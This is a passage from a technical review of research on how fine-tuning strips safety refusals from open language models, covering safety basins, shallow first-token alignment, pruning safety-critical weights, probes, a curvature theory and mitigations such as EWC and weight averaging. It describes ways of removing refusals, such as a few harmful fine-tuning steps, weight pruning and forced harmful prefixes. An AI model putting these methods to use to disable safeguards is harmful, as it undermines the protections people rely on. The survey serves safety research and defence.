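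*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened safety in Llama-3.1-8B, although Cao and colleagues found no loss of safety in the same model from the same dataset. The kind of data therefore doesn't by itself determine whether fine-tuning weakens safety.

These rates are not comparable with those from 2023, because the new judge counted any substantive help as compliance, while the 2023 rate counted only answers with the highest harmfulness score. But the problem persists in open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The study did not include the largest commercial models.

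### The safety basin

If refusals were fragile in every direction, random noise in the weights would destroy them too. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, found that they survive a good deal of it. The team took four open chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Vicuna families and moved each along random directions d from its released weights θ:

θ(α) = θ + αd

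Peng and colleagues scaled d, layer by layer, to the same length as the weights, so the size of α is the relative weight change. They varied α from −0.5 to 0.5 and counted, at intervals, how many of 80 harmful prompts the model failed to refuse. Refusals stayed at their original level for some distance around zero, then disappeared almost all at once. They call the flat region the "safety basin". It was wider for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 than for the 7-billion one.

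A model outside the basin can still be competent. At α = −0.25, Llama-2-7B-Chat solved a simple arithmetic problem and complied with a harmful request. At α = 0.25, it refused the request but did not solve the problem, and at −0.5 and 0.5 it wrote nonsense. The main test counted any answer without a refusal phrase as unsafe, which would include nonsense, but the basin had a similar shape when a separate safety model classified the answers.

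Peng and colleagues think the sharp edge is specific to safety, because scores on three MMLU subjects changed more gradually under the same noise. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found basins for general knowledge, math and coding as well. They report that the basins appear mainly on benchmarks that mark each written answer right or wrong, and that scores based on probabilities change smoothly. So part of the flatness may come from the scoring, because a near-certain refusal can become much less certain before the written answer changes. Chen and colleagues doubt that scoring explains all of it, because inside the basin a model's wording often changed while its final answer stayed correct.

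Fine-tuning can remove refusals with a much smaller change than a random step because its update isn't spread over billions of directions. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random step typically has only about 0.000012 of its length along any one direction. If a single direction removes refusals, a fine-tuning update along it equal to 1% of the weights' length moves the model about 4,000 times as far in that direction as a random step equal to 20% of their length.

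Chen and colleagues moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B equal distances in different directions and compared the effects. Along the worst directions they could find, even the smallest step they tried destroyed the ability they were testing. Along the direction from the original model to a further-trained version by the same developer, the basin looked much as it did for random noise. The direction produced by training on Alpaca had a narrower basin with steeper sides. Along the direction produced by training on harmful examples, refusals collapsed quickly, while knowledge, math and coding scores held up at the same weight distance.

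Peng and colleagues describe harmful fine-tuning as dragging a model out of the basin, and propose measuring risk by the average safety of randomly perturbed models. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 85 on this measure and Vicuna-7B scored 73. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama failed to refuse 85% of 520 harmful prompts and Vicuna failed to refuse 89%, so Llama's higher score came with little extra protection.

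### Refusal in the first few tokens

So little change may be enough to remove refusals because safety training mostly alters the first few tokens of an answer, which leaves fine-tuning little to undo. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The KL divergence between the chat model and its base model on harmful answers was also much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

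Those openings largely determine the rest of the answer. The base version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. When the team forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. When they forced the chat model to begin with the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, its rate of harmful answers rose to 51.5%.

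The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token. If safety training lowers the first token's probability from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the probability of the rest at 0.9, the probability of the whole answer falls from 0.45 to 0.0009. Fine-tuning can then restore the answer by raising only the first token's probability back to 0.5. This adds about 2.8 nats of reverse KL, regardless of the answer's length.

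Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's output distribution changed most at the first few tokens.

To test the explanation further, Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning loss that holds the opening tokens near the chat model, which serves as the reference model. For each token of a training answer, let Δ be the log-probability under the reference minus the log-probability under the new model. The loss for that token is

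(2/β) ln(1 + exp(βΔ))

Its gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by 2σ(βΔ). The multiplier starts at 1, because Δ is initially zero. Once training has made a token ten times as likely as under the reference, the multiplier is 0.02 if β = 2 and 0.89 if β = 0.1. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so learning slows sharply on the opening tokens and continues almost normally on later tokens.

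The constrained runs also used a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. The next table separates the effect of the warm-up from that of the constraint. It gives harmfulness rates, in percent, for Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose rate before training was at most 1.5%.

| Training data | SFT | SFT with warm-up | Constraint | Constraint with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
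| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Obedience examples | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Math problems | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

The constraint accounted for most of the effect when the fine-tuning data was harmful examples. With conversation summaries, the warm-up alone was almost as effective as the two combined, and the constraint alone had no effect. The experiment therefore supports the first-token explanation more strongly for harmful data than for harmless data.

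With harmless data, the main danger may come from the first few large steps. Llama-2-7B-Chat usually opens a helpful answer with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the training answers often start directly with the content. This mismatch produces large gradients at the opening tokens, and Qi and colleagues suggest that the resulting updates also disrupt refusals. In one fine-tuning run on summaries, the harmfulness rate was already 22.1% after ten steps and ended at 25.5% after more than 600.

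The constraint also has to be strongest on the opening tokens. With β = 0.1 for every token, the rate after fine-tuning on harmful examples was 86.2%. Setting β = 2 for every token reduced it to 0.5%, but a model trained on math problems with that setting solved 2.1% of them, compared with 37.4% under the graded constraint.

If refusals are fragile because they are shallow, deeper ones should last longer. Qi and colleagues trained the chat model to return to a refusal even after its response had started harmfully. When the first ten tokens of a harmful response were forced, this training reduced the harmfulness rate from 51.5% to 2.9%. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the rate was still 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original chat model. Shallowness therefore explains some of the fragility, but brief fine-tuning can still easily remove many of the deeper refusals.

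Depth also varies with the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents its training data in stages. The staged version suppressed harmful text about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded.

### Refusal in a small share of the weights

A second explanation is that refusals depend on relatively few weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for these weights in two Llama-2 chat models. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They did this for refusals of harmful requests and for ordinary instructions, then removed the weights that mattered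 for the refusals but not for the ordinary instructions.

Removing less than 3% of the weights made the 7-billion-parameter model comply with nearly all of 100 harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Removing the top-scoring safety weights, including those also needed to follow ordinary instructions, lowered accuracy to about 35%. Many of the weights behind refusals evidently support general ability too.

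Changing a small share of a model's weights can still move the model far from its starting weights. Setting 3% of the weights to zero moves it by √0.03, or about 17%, of the length of the full weight vector, if the removed weights are of average size. This is more than ten times the estimated change in the five-step run on Llama-2.

Fine-tuning does not seem to remove refusals by changing the weights most important for safety. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary Alpaca examples and froze different shares of its weights, starting with those most important for safety. After 50 examples, the model failed to refuse 91% of harmful requests whether they froze none of the weights or 48% of them. Freezing 67% lowered the figure only to 85%. Freezing 48% helped more after only ten examples, lowering the rate from 53% to 34%.

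Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. Freezing a weight is equivalent to an infinitely strong penalty on moving it, so the result is a warning about EWC and similar methods. Even if the most important weights are completely protected, changes to the other weights can still change the model's behavior.

### Recognition without refusal

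A model that refuses less often may have lost the internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or it may have kept it but stopped acting on it. Cao and colleagues used linear probes to tell these cases apart. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the thousands of numbers that make up a model's internal state at one token, then classifies the request by whether the sum exceeds a threshold.

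The team trained probes on each original chat model, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The probes still work only if the fine-tuned model represents the information they detect closely enough to the way the original did. Training new probes wouldn't test this, since they might work even if the representation had changed.

They read the model's state at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer, which is part of the formatting that marks the model's turn. At each position they calculated

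separation = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation

and divided it by the separation in the original model. A ratio of 1 means that the frozen probe distinguishes the two kinds of request as well as before. Refusals counted as weakened if harmful compliance had risen by at least 10 points.

| Fine-tuned models | End of request | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
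| Refusals kept (54 models, median) | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Refusals weakened (84 models, median) | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning (range) | 0.98–1.05 | 0.23–0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning (range) | 1.02–1.07 | 0.32–0.41 |

At the end of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 models, including a Ministral model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. In the models with weakened refusals, the internal states had moved by a median of 0.54 times the distance between the average harmful and harmless states, but the two groups remained separated.

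Just before the answer, the probe's scores for harmful requests had shifted toward those for harmless ones. Models whose compliance with harmful requests had risen more retained less separation between the two groups (rank correlation −0.87). The shift was also largest for the requests that a model went on to answer. The probe still ranked nearly all harmful requests above harmless ones at this point, but its original threshold missed a median of 39% of the harmful requests in the models with weakened refusals.

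In the 22 LoRA runs the team tracked that ended in a weakened refusal, the median ratio just before the answer fell to 0.50 after only 25 of the 200 steps, close to its final value of 0.45. By then, harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. The reading at the end of the request stayed intact at every checkpoint. Most of the rise in compliance came after the ratio fell, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the internal change caused the extra compliance.

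Some of the near-perfect separation comes from the test itself, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from new sources, the probes were less accurate even in the original models, and the median ratio in models with weakened refusals was 0.84 at the end of the request and 0.46 just before the answer. Fine-tuning also disturbs information unrelated to harm just before the answer. A probe for the length of the request lost separation there too, though in models with weakened refusals it lost less (a ratio of 0.58) than the harmfulness probe.

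A fine-tuned model that complies with nine harmful requests in ten has mostly lost its disposition to refuse across situations, even if a probe can still detect information inside it about whether a request is harmful. That information may not have come from safety training, since Cao and colleagues cite other work in which probes could already read harmfulness in base models. Its survival is therefore weak evidence that the safety training itself survives. Fine-tuning has more probably weakened the link between that information and the first words of the answer.

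Cao and colleagues suggest that a monitor built for the original chat model could use the surviving information to detect harmful requests even after harmless fine-tuning. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a similar signal partway through harmful answers. When the researchers inserted the formatting tokens that normally introduce the model's turn, a linear probe could clearly detect harmfulness at those tokens, and the signal was clearer the further the answer had gone. Both findings concern detection, and Cao and colleagues leave open whether the signal at the end of the request can restore refusals.

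## A curvature theory of why harmless training data weakens safety

Training on harmful examples removes refusals because it directly rewards compliance. It is harder to explain why training on ordinary instructions sometimes removes them too. If refusals depend on a few of the billions of directions in which the weights can move, an update for an unrelated task should almost always miss those directions. In February 2026, Max Springer, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues proposed that such an update does miss them at first, but that the curvature of the new task's loss then bends the training path toward them.

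### Why a random update should be safe

Springer's team defined safety loss as the forward KL divergence from a safety-trained reference model, averaged over prompts that test safety. For a small weight change d, this is about ½dᵀFd, where F is the Fisher information matrix on those prompts. If the change has length r and a random direction among n weights, the average loss is

r² × (sum of the eigenvalues of F) / 2n

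Suppose a model with 7 billion weights has 100 directions with curvature 1,000 and is flat in all the others. A step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 5 nats if it is entirely within those 100 directions, but by an average of only 0.00000007 nats if its direction is random.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can do far more damage than this, so its updates can't be random with respect to safety. A simple explanation is that the new task's gradient already points partly along the sensitive directions when training begins. The weights then drift along those directions in proportion to training time, and the safety loss grows with its square. The team accept that this happens in some cases, but their main result concerns gradients that initially avoid the sensitive directions.

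### How the path bends

Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss at the reference weights, H that loss's matrix of second derivatives, and P the projection onto the sensitive directions. What the team call the alignment instability condition has three parts:

- **Concentrated sensitivity:** a small number of F's eigenvalues are at least λ, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
- **Initial orthogonality:** ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, so the gradient has almost no component along the sensitive directions.
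- **Curvature coupling:** ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ, so the gradient turns toward those directions as training proceeds.

The factor F^½ multiplies movement in each direction by the square root of the curvature in that direction, so the squared length of F^½d is dᵀFd.

The derivation treats training as a smooth path on which the weights move at velocity −g. Training time t is then roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. As the weights move, the gradient changes, which gives the path an acceleration of Hg:

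θ(t) − θ₀ = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³

Along the sensitive directions, the first term is small and the second is not. The drift, weighted by F^½, is therefore at least

γt²/2 − εt − terms of order t³

The safety loss is about half the square of this drift. If ε is negligible, this equals γ²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the bound by 16. If the gradient overlapped the sensitive directions from the start, doubling the time would multiply the loss by only 4.

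A model with two weights shows the effect. Let x be an ordinary weight and y a safety-sensitive one, both starting at zero, and let the new task's loss be −x + xy. The initial gradient is (−1, 0), so training at first increases x without changing y. But once x is positive, lowering y also reduces the loss. After time t, x is about t and y is about −t²/2. If the safety loss is 50y², it rises to about 0.00125 nats at t = 0.1 and 0.02 nats at t = 0.2.

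### Weak points in the argument

The theory assumes that the reference model is already optimal for safety. A weaker version in the appendix still requires that no small step can improve it. Real models don't meet this standard. All eight that Cao and colleagues tested complied with some harmful requests even before fine-tuning. KL divergence also counts every change as a loss, even when the model refuses more, as Gemma-3-12B did after training on math or medical questions.

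The bound also applies only during a limited period. It is positive only after t = 2ε/γ, which is 0.2 if ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.1. The full proof multiplies ε by the square root of F's largest eigenvalue, so an eigenvalue of 100 would delay that point tenfold. But the expansion is accurate only early in training, up to a time the theorem doesn't specify, so it could fail before the bound becomes positive.

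The final formula includes the sensitivity constant twice. It gives a loss that grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴, but γ already includes F^½. In the two-weight example, λ is 100 and γ is 10, so γ²t⁴/8 gives the correct loss of 12.5t⁴, and multiplying by λ again would make it 100 times too large. Removing the extra λ doesn't change the fourth power, but the formula as written overstates how much faster damage grows in sharper directions.

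The fourth-power bound has a more serious gap. The total weight change grows in proportion to t, so the quadratic formula for safety loss has an error of order t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error can exceed the bound. Suppose the safety loss in the two-weight example is 50(y + x²/2)² instead of 50y². The starting curvature is the same, and all three conditions still hold. But y and x²/2 nearly cancel along the training path, so the loss at t = 0.2 is about 0.000002 nats instead of 0.02.

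In this example, the sensitive direction rotates as x grows. The appendix considers rotation, but its result holds only if the coupling is strong enough compared with the speed of rotation. The three conditions alone therefore don't guarantee fourth-power growth, though it is still a reasonable expectation for many models. If a model's outputs don't change in proportion to t, they will usually change in proportion to t², and KL divergence grows with the square of that change, or t⁴.

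Springer's team describe the loss of safety under these conditions as "structurally inevitable". But they assume, as the coupling condition, that the path accelerates toward the sensitive directions, and they do not prove that ordinary fine-tuning satisfies this condition. Four of the same researchers were more cautious in June, in an abstract by Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) listed as *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*. There they describe the conditions as sufficient for degradation and write that curvature "can" cause the drift.

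The quadratic formula doesn't make the damage unavoidable either. Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, use it to define a region of safe updates, where ½dᵀFd stays below a chosen limit. The region is an ellipsoid around the reference weights, narrow along sensitive directions and long along flat ones. Training that stays inside it would preserve safety, as far as the approximation holds.

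### The overlap score

To test whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, Springer's team estimated F from the gradients of 100 safe answers, after compressing each weight matrix's gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection. The eigenvalues fell off sharply, but a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, regardless of how many directions matter. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) provides better evidence. In that study, the gradient from a single refusal example was concentrated in a few directions, and different safety examples pushed models in nearly the same ones.

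The team then asked whether F could distinguish harmful fine-tuning from safe fine-tuning. For each weight matrix, they compressed the finished weight change to a vector u with the same random projection and calculated

overlap score = uᵀFu

This is twice the quadratic estimate of the KL divergence that the change causes. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. "Selected Alpaca" is a set of 100 harmless examples that other researchers had identified, by comparing gradients, as likely to weaken safety in Llama-2.

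| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Conversation summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K math problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Selected Alpaca | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
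| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, the overlap score was higher for bad advice and harmful examples than for the ordinary datasets. It did not clearly separate selected Alpaca from the ordinary datasets, although selected Alpaca made both models much more harmful. The team blame noise from the random projection or the variety of Alpaca's examples. The ordinary datasets had low scores as a group, so the score also seems not to have reflected the effect of math problems on Qwen. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. The team suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which makes a Fisher matrix from the original model less reliable.

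They also write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but the Llama model's score did not rise after LoRA training on summaries or math problems.

Even where the score worked, it is weak evidence for the theory. It requires the finished weight change, so a developer can't use it to spot a risk before training. It also quadruples when an update doubles in size, so a high score may mean only that the weights moved far. The projection makes this worse because compressing two vectors to 4,096 numbers adds an error of about 0.016 to the cosine between them. If the true cosine between an update and the safety gradients is much smaller than that, the score mostly reflects the lengths of the vectors.

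The team did not measure the curvature coupling, which they thought would take too much computation. But a developer can estimate Hg without the full matrix H by taking a tiny step along g, recalculating the gradient, and dividing the change in the gradient by the size of the step. Without such a measurement, the experiments don't show whether the path bends toward the sensitive directions or overlaps them at the start.

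Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, provide some support for early overlap. In Llama and Qwen models, they found the main directions in which alignment or safety training had changed each weight matrix. They then fine-tuned the models on math problems or harmful answers. Neither kind of fine-tuning changed the weights more along those directions than along random ones. But the part of the update along those directions had a larger effect on both math skill and harmfulness than an equally large part along random directions.

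Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions affect behavior in general, not safety specifically. If so, an ordinary task could disturb safety from the first step, even without curvature. The study does not directly test the curvature theory, because its directions come from weight changes and not from F.

### Sharpness in the last layers

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how the safety curvature changes during training. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both as released and after further safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They fine-tuned each version on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, using full fine-tuning, LoRA, and ASAM (adaptive sharpness-aware minimization), which favors weights whose neighbors also have a low loss. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer after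 fine-tuning on 100 examples (before the slash) and 5,000 examples (after it).

| Model and extra safety examples | Before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2 | 75.4 / 71.2 | 2.4 / 44.8 | 63.3 / 68.5 |
| Llama, 256 | 0 | 85.7 / 74.8 | 24.5 / 58.8 | 77.6 / 67.3 |
| Llama, 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 / 67.6 | 11.0 / 31.2 | 42.1 / 49.4 |
| Qwen, none | 7.3 | 63.6 / 57.9 | 4.5 / 9.1 | 32.7 / 60.3 |
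| Qwen, 256 | 0 | 72.4 / 69.4 | 0.1 / 21.2 | 18.7 / 52.1 |
| Qwen, 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 / 57.6 | 2.5 / 16.7 | 24.5 / 34.2 |

LoRA protected refusals well at first, but less well after 5,000 examples. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered the released Llama model's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%, though Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability after 100 examples as mild. LoRA left the score at 68.2%, so it may have preserved refusals partly because it changed the whole model less.

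For each weight matrix, the team estimated F once from 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals and once from 100 science questions paired with correct answers. They used the largest eigenvalue of F to measure the weight matrix's sharpness. In the baseline model, this eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 eigenvalues for safety and 27% for science. Both estimates used the same number of examples, so the comparison is better evidence that safety is concentrated than a low rank alone would be.

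Further safety training reduced the safety sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then reduced it further in the middle layers, but raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer's feed-forward output matrix. Fine-tuning on science questions raised it 1.2-fold in the same matrix.

These results are consistent with the view of Springer's team that safety depends on relatively few directions, but conflict with their view that a safety-trained model sits in a sharply curved region. Guo and colleagues found that such a model was unusually flat and became sharp again only after fine-tuning. Low curvature is expected in a model that refuses almost every time. It also means that a Fisher matrix measured before fine-tuning may poorly predict the damage.

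Another weakness in the measurements is that both teams calculated gradients on fixed answers instead of answers sampled from the model. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) showed in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that this "empirical Fisher" does not generally capture curvature. For example, suppose a model refuses with probability p, and one weight shifts the log-odds of refusal. The true Fisher value is p(1 − p), while the empirical value with refusal as the fixed answer is (1 − p)².

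| Probability of refusal | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |

The empirical value keeps rising as refusals disappear. The 11.2-fold increase may therefore be partly a result of losing refusals rather than the cause of it, although this wouldn't explain why the increase appeared only in the final layers.

To look for a cause, Guo and colleagues copied the internal state after a given layer from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, just before the first word of the answer. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over compliance words. But only a normalization step and the output matrix follow that state, so copying it almost guarantees the original output, wherever in the network the damage occurred. Copying only the last layer's weights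 would better test whether that layer is responsible.

The team also tested whether the damage requires training examples whose gradients conflict with safety. They used two published methods to pick the 100 least conflicting Alpaca examples for the Llama models. Unsafe answers still rose to 53–55% with one method and 62–71% with the other, compared with 63–83% for random examples. Springer's theory would predict this if the chosen examples' gradients avoided the sensitive directions. The rankings don't establish that they did, because even the least conflicting examples in a dataset may overlap those directions.

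Restoring refusals took few safety examples. Ten brought unsafe answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. *Safety at One Shot* reports recovery with a single safety example, and attributes this to different safety examples pushing the weights in similar directions. Guo and colleagues infer that fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of harm intact but disrupts how that representation affects the output, which fits the probe results of Cao and colleagues.

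They also cite the finding that forcing answers to begin with a refusal phrase cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with the most safety training. This is weaker evidence because a similar phrase worked just as well on the base version of Llama-2, which had no safety training to preserve.

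## Fine-tuning methods that keep weights near a safety-trained model

Since brief fine-tuning can remove refusals, a developer might try to keep the weights near those of a model that still refuses. The reference model then has to be the safety-trained checkpoint. Let θ_base be the pretrained weights and θ_safe the weights after safety training, where the new fine-tuning starts. At the first step, an L2-SP penalty toward θ_base adds

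α(θ_safe − θ_base)

to the gradient, so it starts to undo the safety training before the model has learned anything new. It does most damage along directions that the new task doesn't use. By the quadratic formula for L2-SP, if the penalty has strength 0.1 and the new task's loss has curvature 0.001 along some direction and is indifferent to the safety change there, only about 1% of that change survives. A penalty toward θ_safe has no such effect. LoRA gets the reference right automatically when a developer applies it to the safety-trained model, because those are the weights it freezes. Researchers sometimes call the safety-trained checkpoint the "base" or "pretrained" model, which makes their descriptions easy to misread.

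Some indirect evidence suggests that the choice of checkpoint matters in practice. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested "base" and "aligned" versions of Lisa, an earlier method that limits drift during fine-tuning. After training on harmless news articles, the "base" version gave unsafe answers to 26.4% of harmful requests, and the "aligned" version to 2.4%. The labels suggest that the versions used different checkpoints, but the paper doesn't define them. The "base" version may simply have started from a model that never learned to refuse.

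### Direct tests of L2-SP and EWC

Two studies tested whether plain weight penalties preserve refusals during fine-tuning. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca with an L2 penalty. They describe it only as a penalty on large weight updates, but they cite work on pulling weights back toward their initial values, so the penalty appears to be L2-SP with the chat model as the reference.

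The table compares it with other methods from the same study. "Harmful" is the percentage of 520 harmful prompts that the model answered without a refusal phrase. "Useful" is the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test in which GPT-4o rated its answers from 1 to 10. A-GEM removes the part of an update that would raise the loss on stored safety examples.

| Method | Uses safety examples | Dolly, harmful | Dolly, useful | Alpaca, harmful | Alpaca, useful |
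|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No | 15.96 | 4.46 | 18.46 | 4.98 |
| L2 penalty | No | 14.42 | 3.81 | 18.46 | 4.13 |
| Tuned training settings | No | 4.62 | 4.89 | 8.08 | 4.67 |
| Weight averaging | No | 2.70 | 4.33 | 3.08 | 5.38 |
| Safety examples mixed in | Yes | 4.81 | 4.30 | 9.81 | 4.97 |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.58 | 3.81 | 2.31 | 4.16 |

The L2 penalty prevented 8 harmful answers out of 520 on Dolly and none on Alpaca, and it made the model less useful on both. This may be because the penalty's gradient is proportional to the distance already moved, so it is zero at the start and weak during the first few steps, when Qi and colleagues saw most of the damage from harmless data. But Kim and colleagues report only one result per dataset, so a different penalty strength might have worked better.

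Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested EWC. They first safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. They then trained the model with LoRA on math problems, movie reviews or Python code, using EWC to penalize movement away from the safety-trained weights. Each cell below shows the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, averaged over three test sets, followed by the score on the new task.

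| Method | What it holds in place | Math | Reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Nothing | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | Weights | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | Last hidden state, on the new data | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| Dark experience replay | Outputs, on stored safety prompts | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |

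EWC reduced unsafe answers in all three cases. The penalty was too weak on math, where the model still answered almost half of the harmful requests, and too strong on code, where the model lost more than half of its score on the new task. A safety-trained model's near-certain refusals produce low Fisher values, so EWC may have poorly estimated which weights to protect.

Learning without forgetting is the fairest comparison with EWC, since it stores no safety prompts. It adds

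β‖h(x) − h_safe(x)‖²

to the loss, where h(x) is the new model's last hidden state on a training input x, and h_safe(x) is the safety-trained model's. This protected refusals on math far better than EWC did, though it cost the model 4.4 points on the task, compared with 1.0 for EWC. Dark experience replay instead stores 250 to 500 safety prompts with the safety-trained model's logits (the raw scores it gives each possible next token) and penalizes the squared change in those logits. Part of its advantage probably comes from training on safety prompts at all, which EWC uses only once, to estimate F.

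These two studies provide little evidence that L2-SP or EWC preserves refusals. Neither measures how the tradeoff changes with penalty strength, and both used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023.

### Averaging weights along the training path

Kim and colleagues blame much of the usual damage to safety on poor training settings. They lowered the learning rate, used larger batches, and accumulated gradients over several batches before each update. They also made more passes through the data to make up for slower learning. On Dolly, the best settings cut harmful answers from 15.96% to 4.62% and made the model more useful. On Alpaca, they cut harmful answers by more than half but made the model slightly less useful. The choice of data also mattered. After training on 50,000 examples from ORCA, another set of ordinary instructions, the model gave harmful answers only 0.19% of the time.

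They also propose a method that needs less tuning. The optimizer trains the weights θ_t as usual, while the program keeps a running average:

average_t = η × average_(t−1) + (1 − η) × θ_t

The average starts at the chat model's weights, and a larger η makes it change more slowly. Averaging lowered the harmful rate on Dolly to 2.70%. It lowered the rate from 63.5% to 3.1% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and from 49.0% to 1.5% for a 3-billion-parameter Phi-3 model. Averaging helped less against WildJailbreak's disguised requests, lowering the harmful rate from 83.1% to 70.6% for Qwen and from 57.5% to 37.3% for Llama.

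The published rule doesn't explain these results. After t updates, the starting weights make up only ηᵗ of the average. Kim and colleagues give η as 0.1 in one place and 0.25 in another. Even at 0.25, their share is below one in a million after ten updates, and a single pass through Dolly takes hundreds. The average should therefore be almost identical to the latest trained weights, and equally unsafe.

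A different rule would fit the results better. Suppose the program mixed the original weights back in after every update:

θ ← ηθ₀ + (1 − η)θ

With η = 0.25 and steps of equal length in one direction, the model would stop moving away once it was three steps from the start. This amounts to a very strong L2-SP penalty applied directly to the weights. It would also explain why averaging only once every five or ten updates left the harmful rate above 12%. The paper's description doesn't make clear whether the program did this. If it did, the result is evidence that a strong enough pull toward the chat model can preserve refusals, and the L2 penalty in the same study may have had a weak effect because it was too small.

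### Merging the tuned model back

A developer can also fine-tune as usual, then move the weights back toward the original model. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned a safety-trained model with LoRA, then averaged the original and tuned weights, the same operation that reduced forgetting in RLHF. They chose λ, the fraction of the update that the merged model keeps, by performance on the new task, without using any safety data. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over three training runs. Unsafe answers are given as a percentage of responses to the 330 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues' first study. The original model answered 1.2% of these unsafely.

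| New task | Task score, original | Tuned | Merged | Unsafe (%), tuned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 14.8 | 6.4 |
| Medical advice | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 38.9 | 4.1 |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
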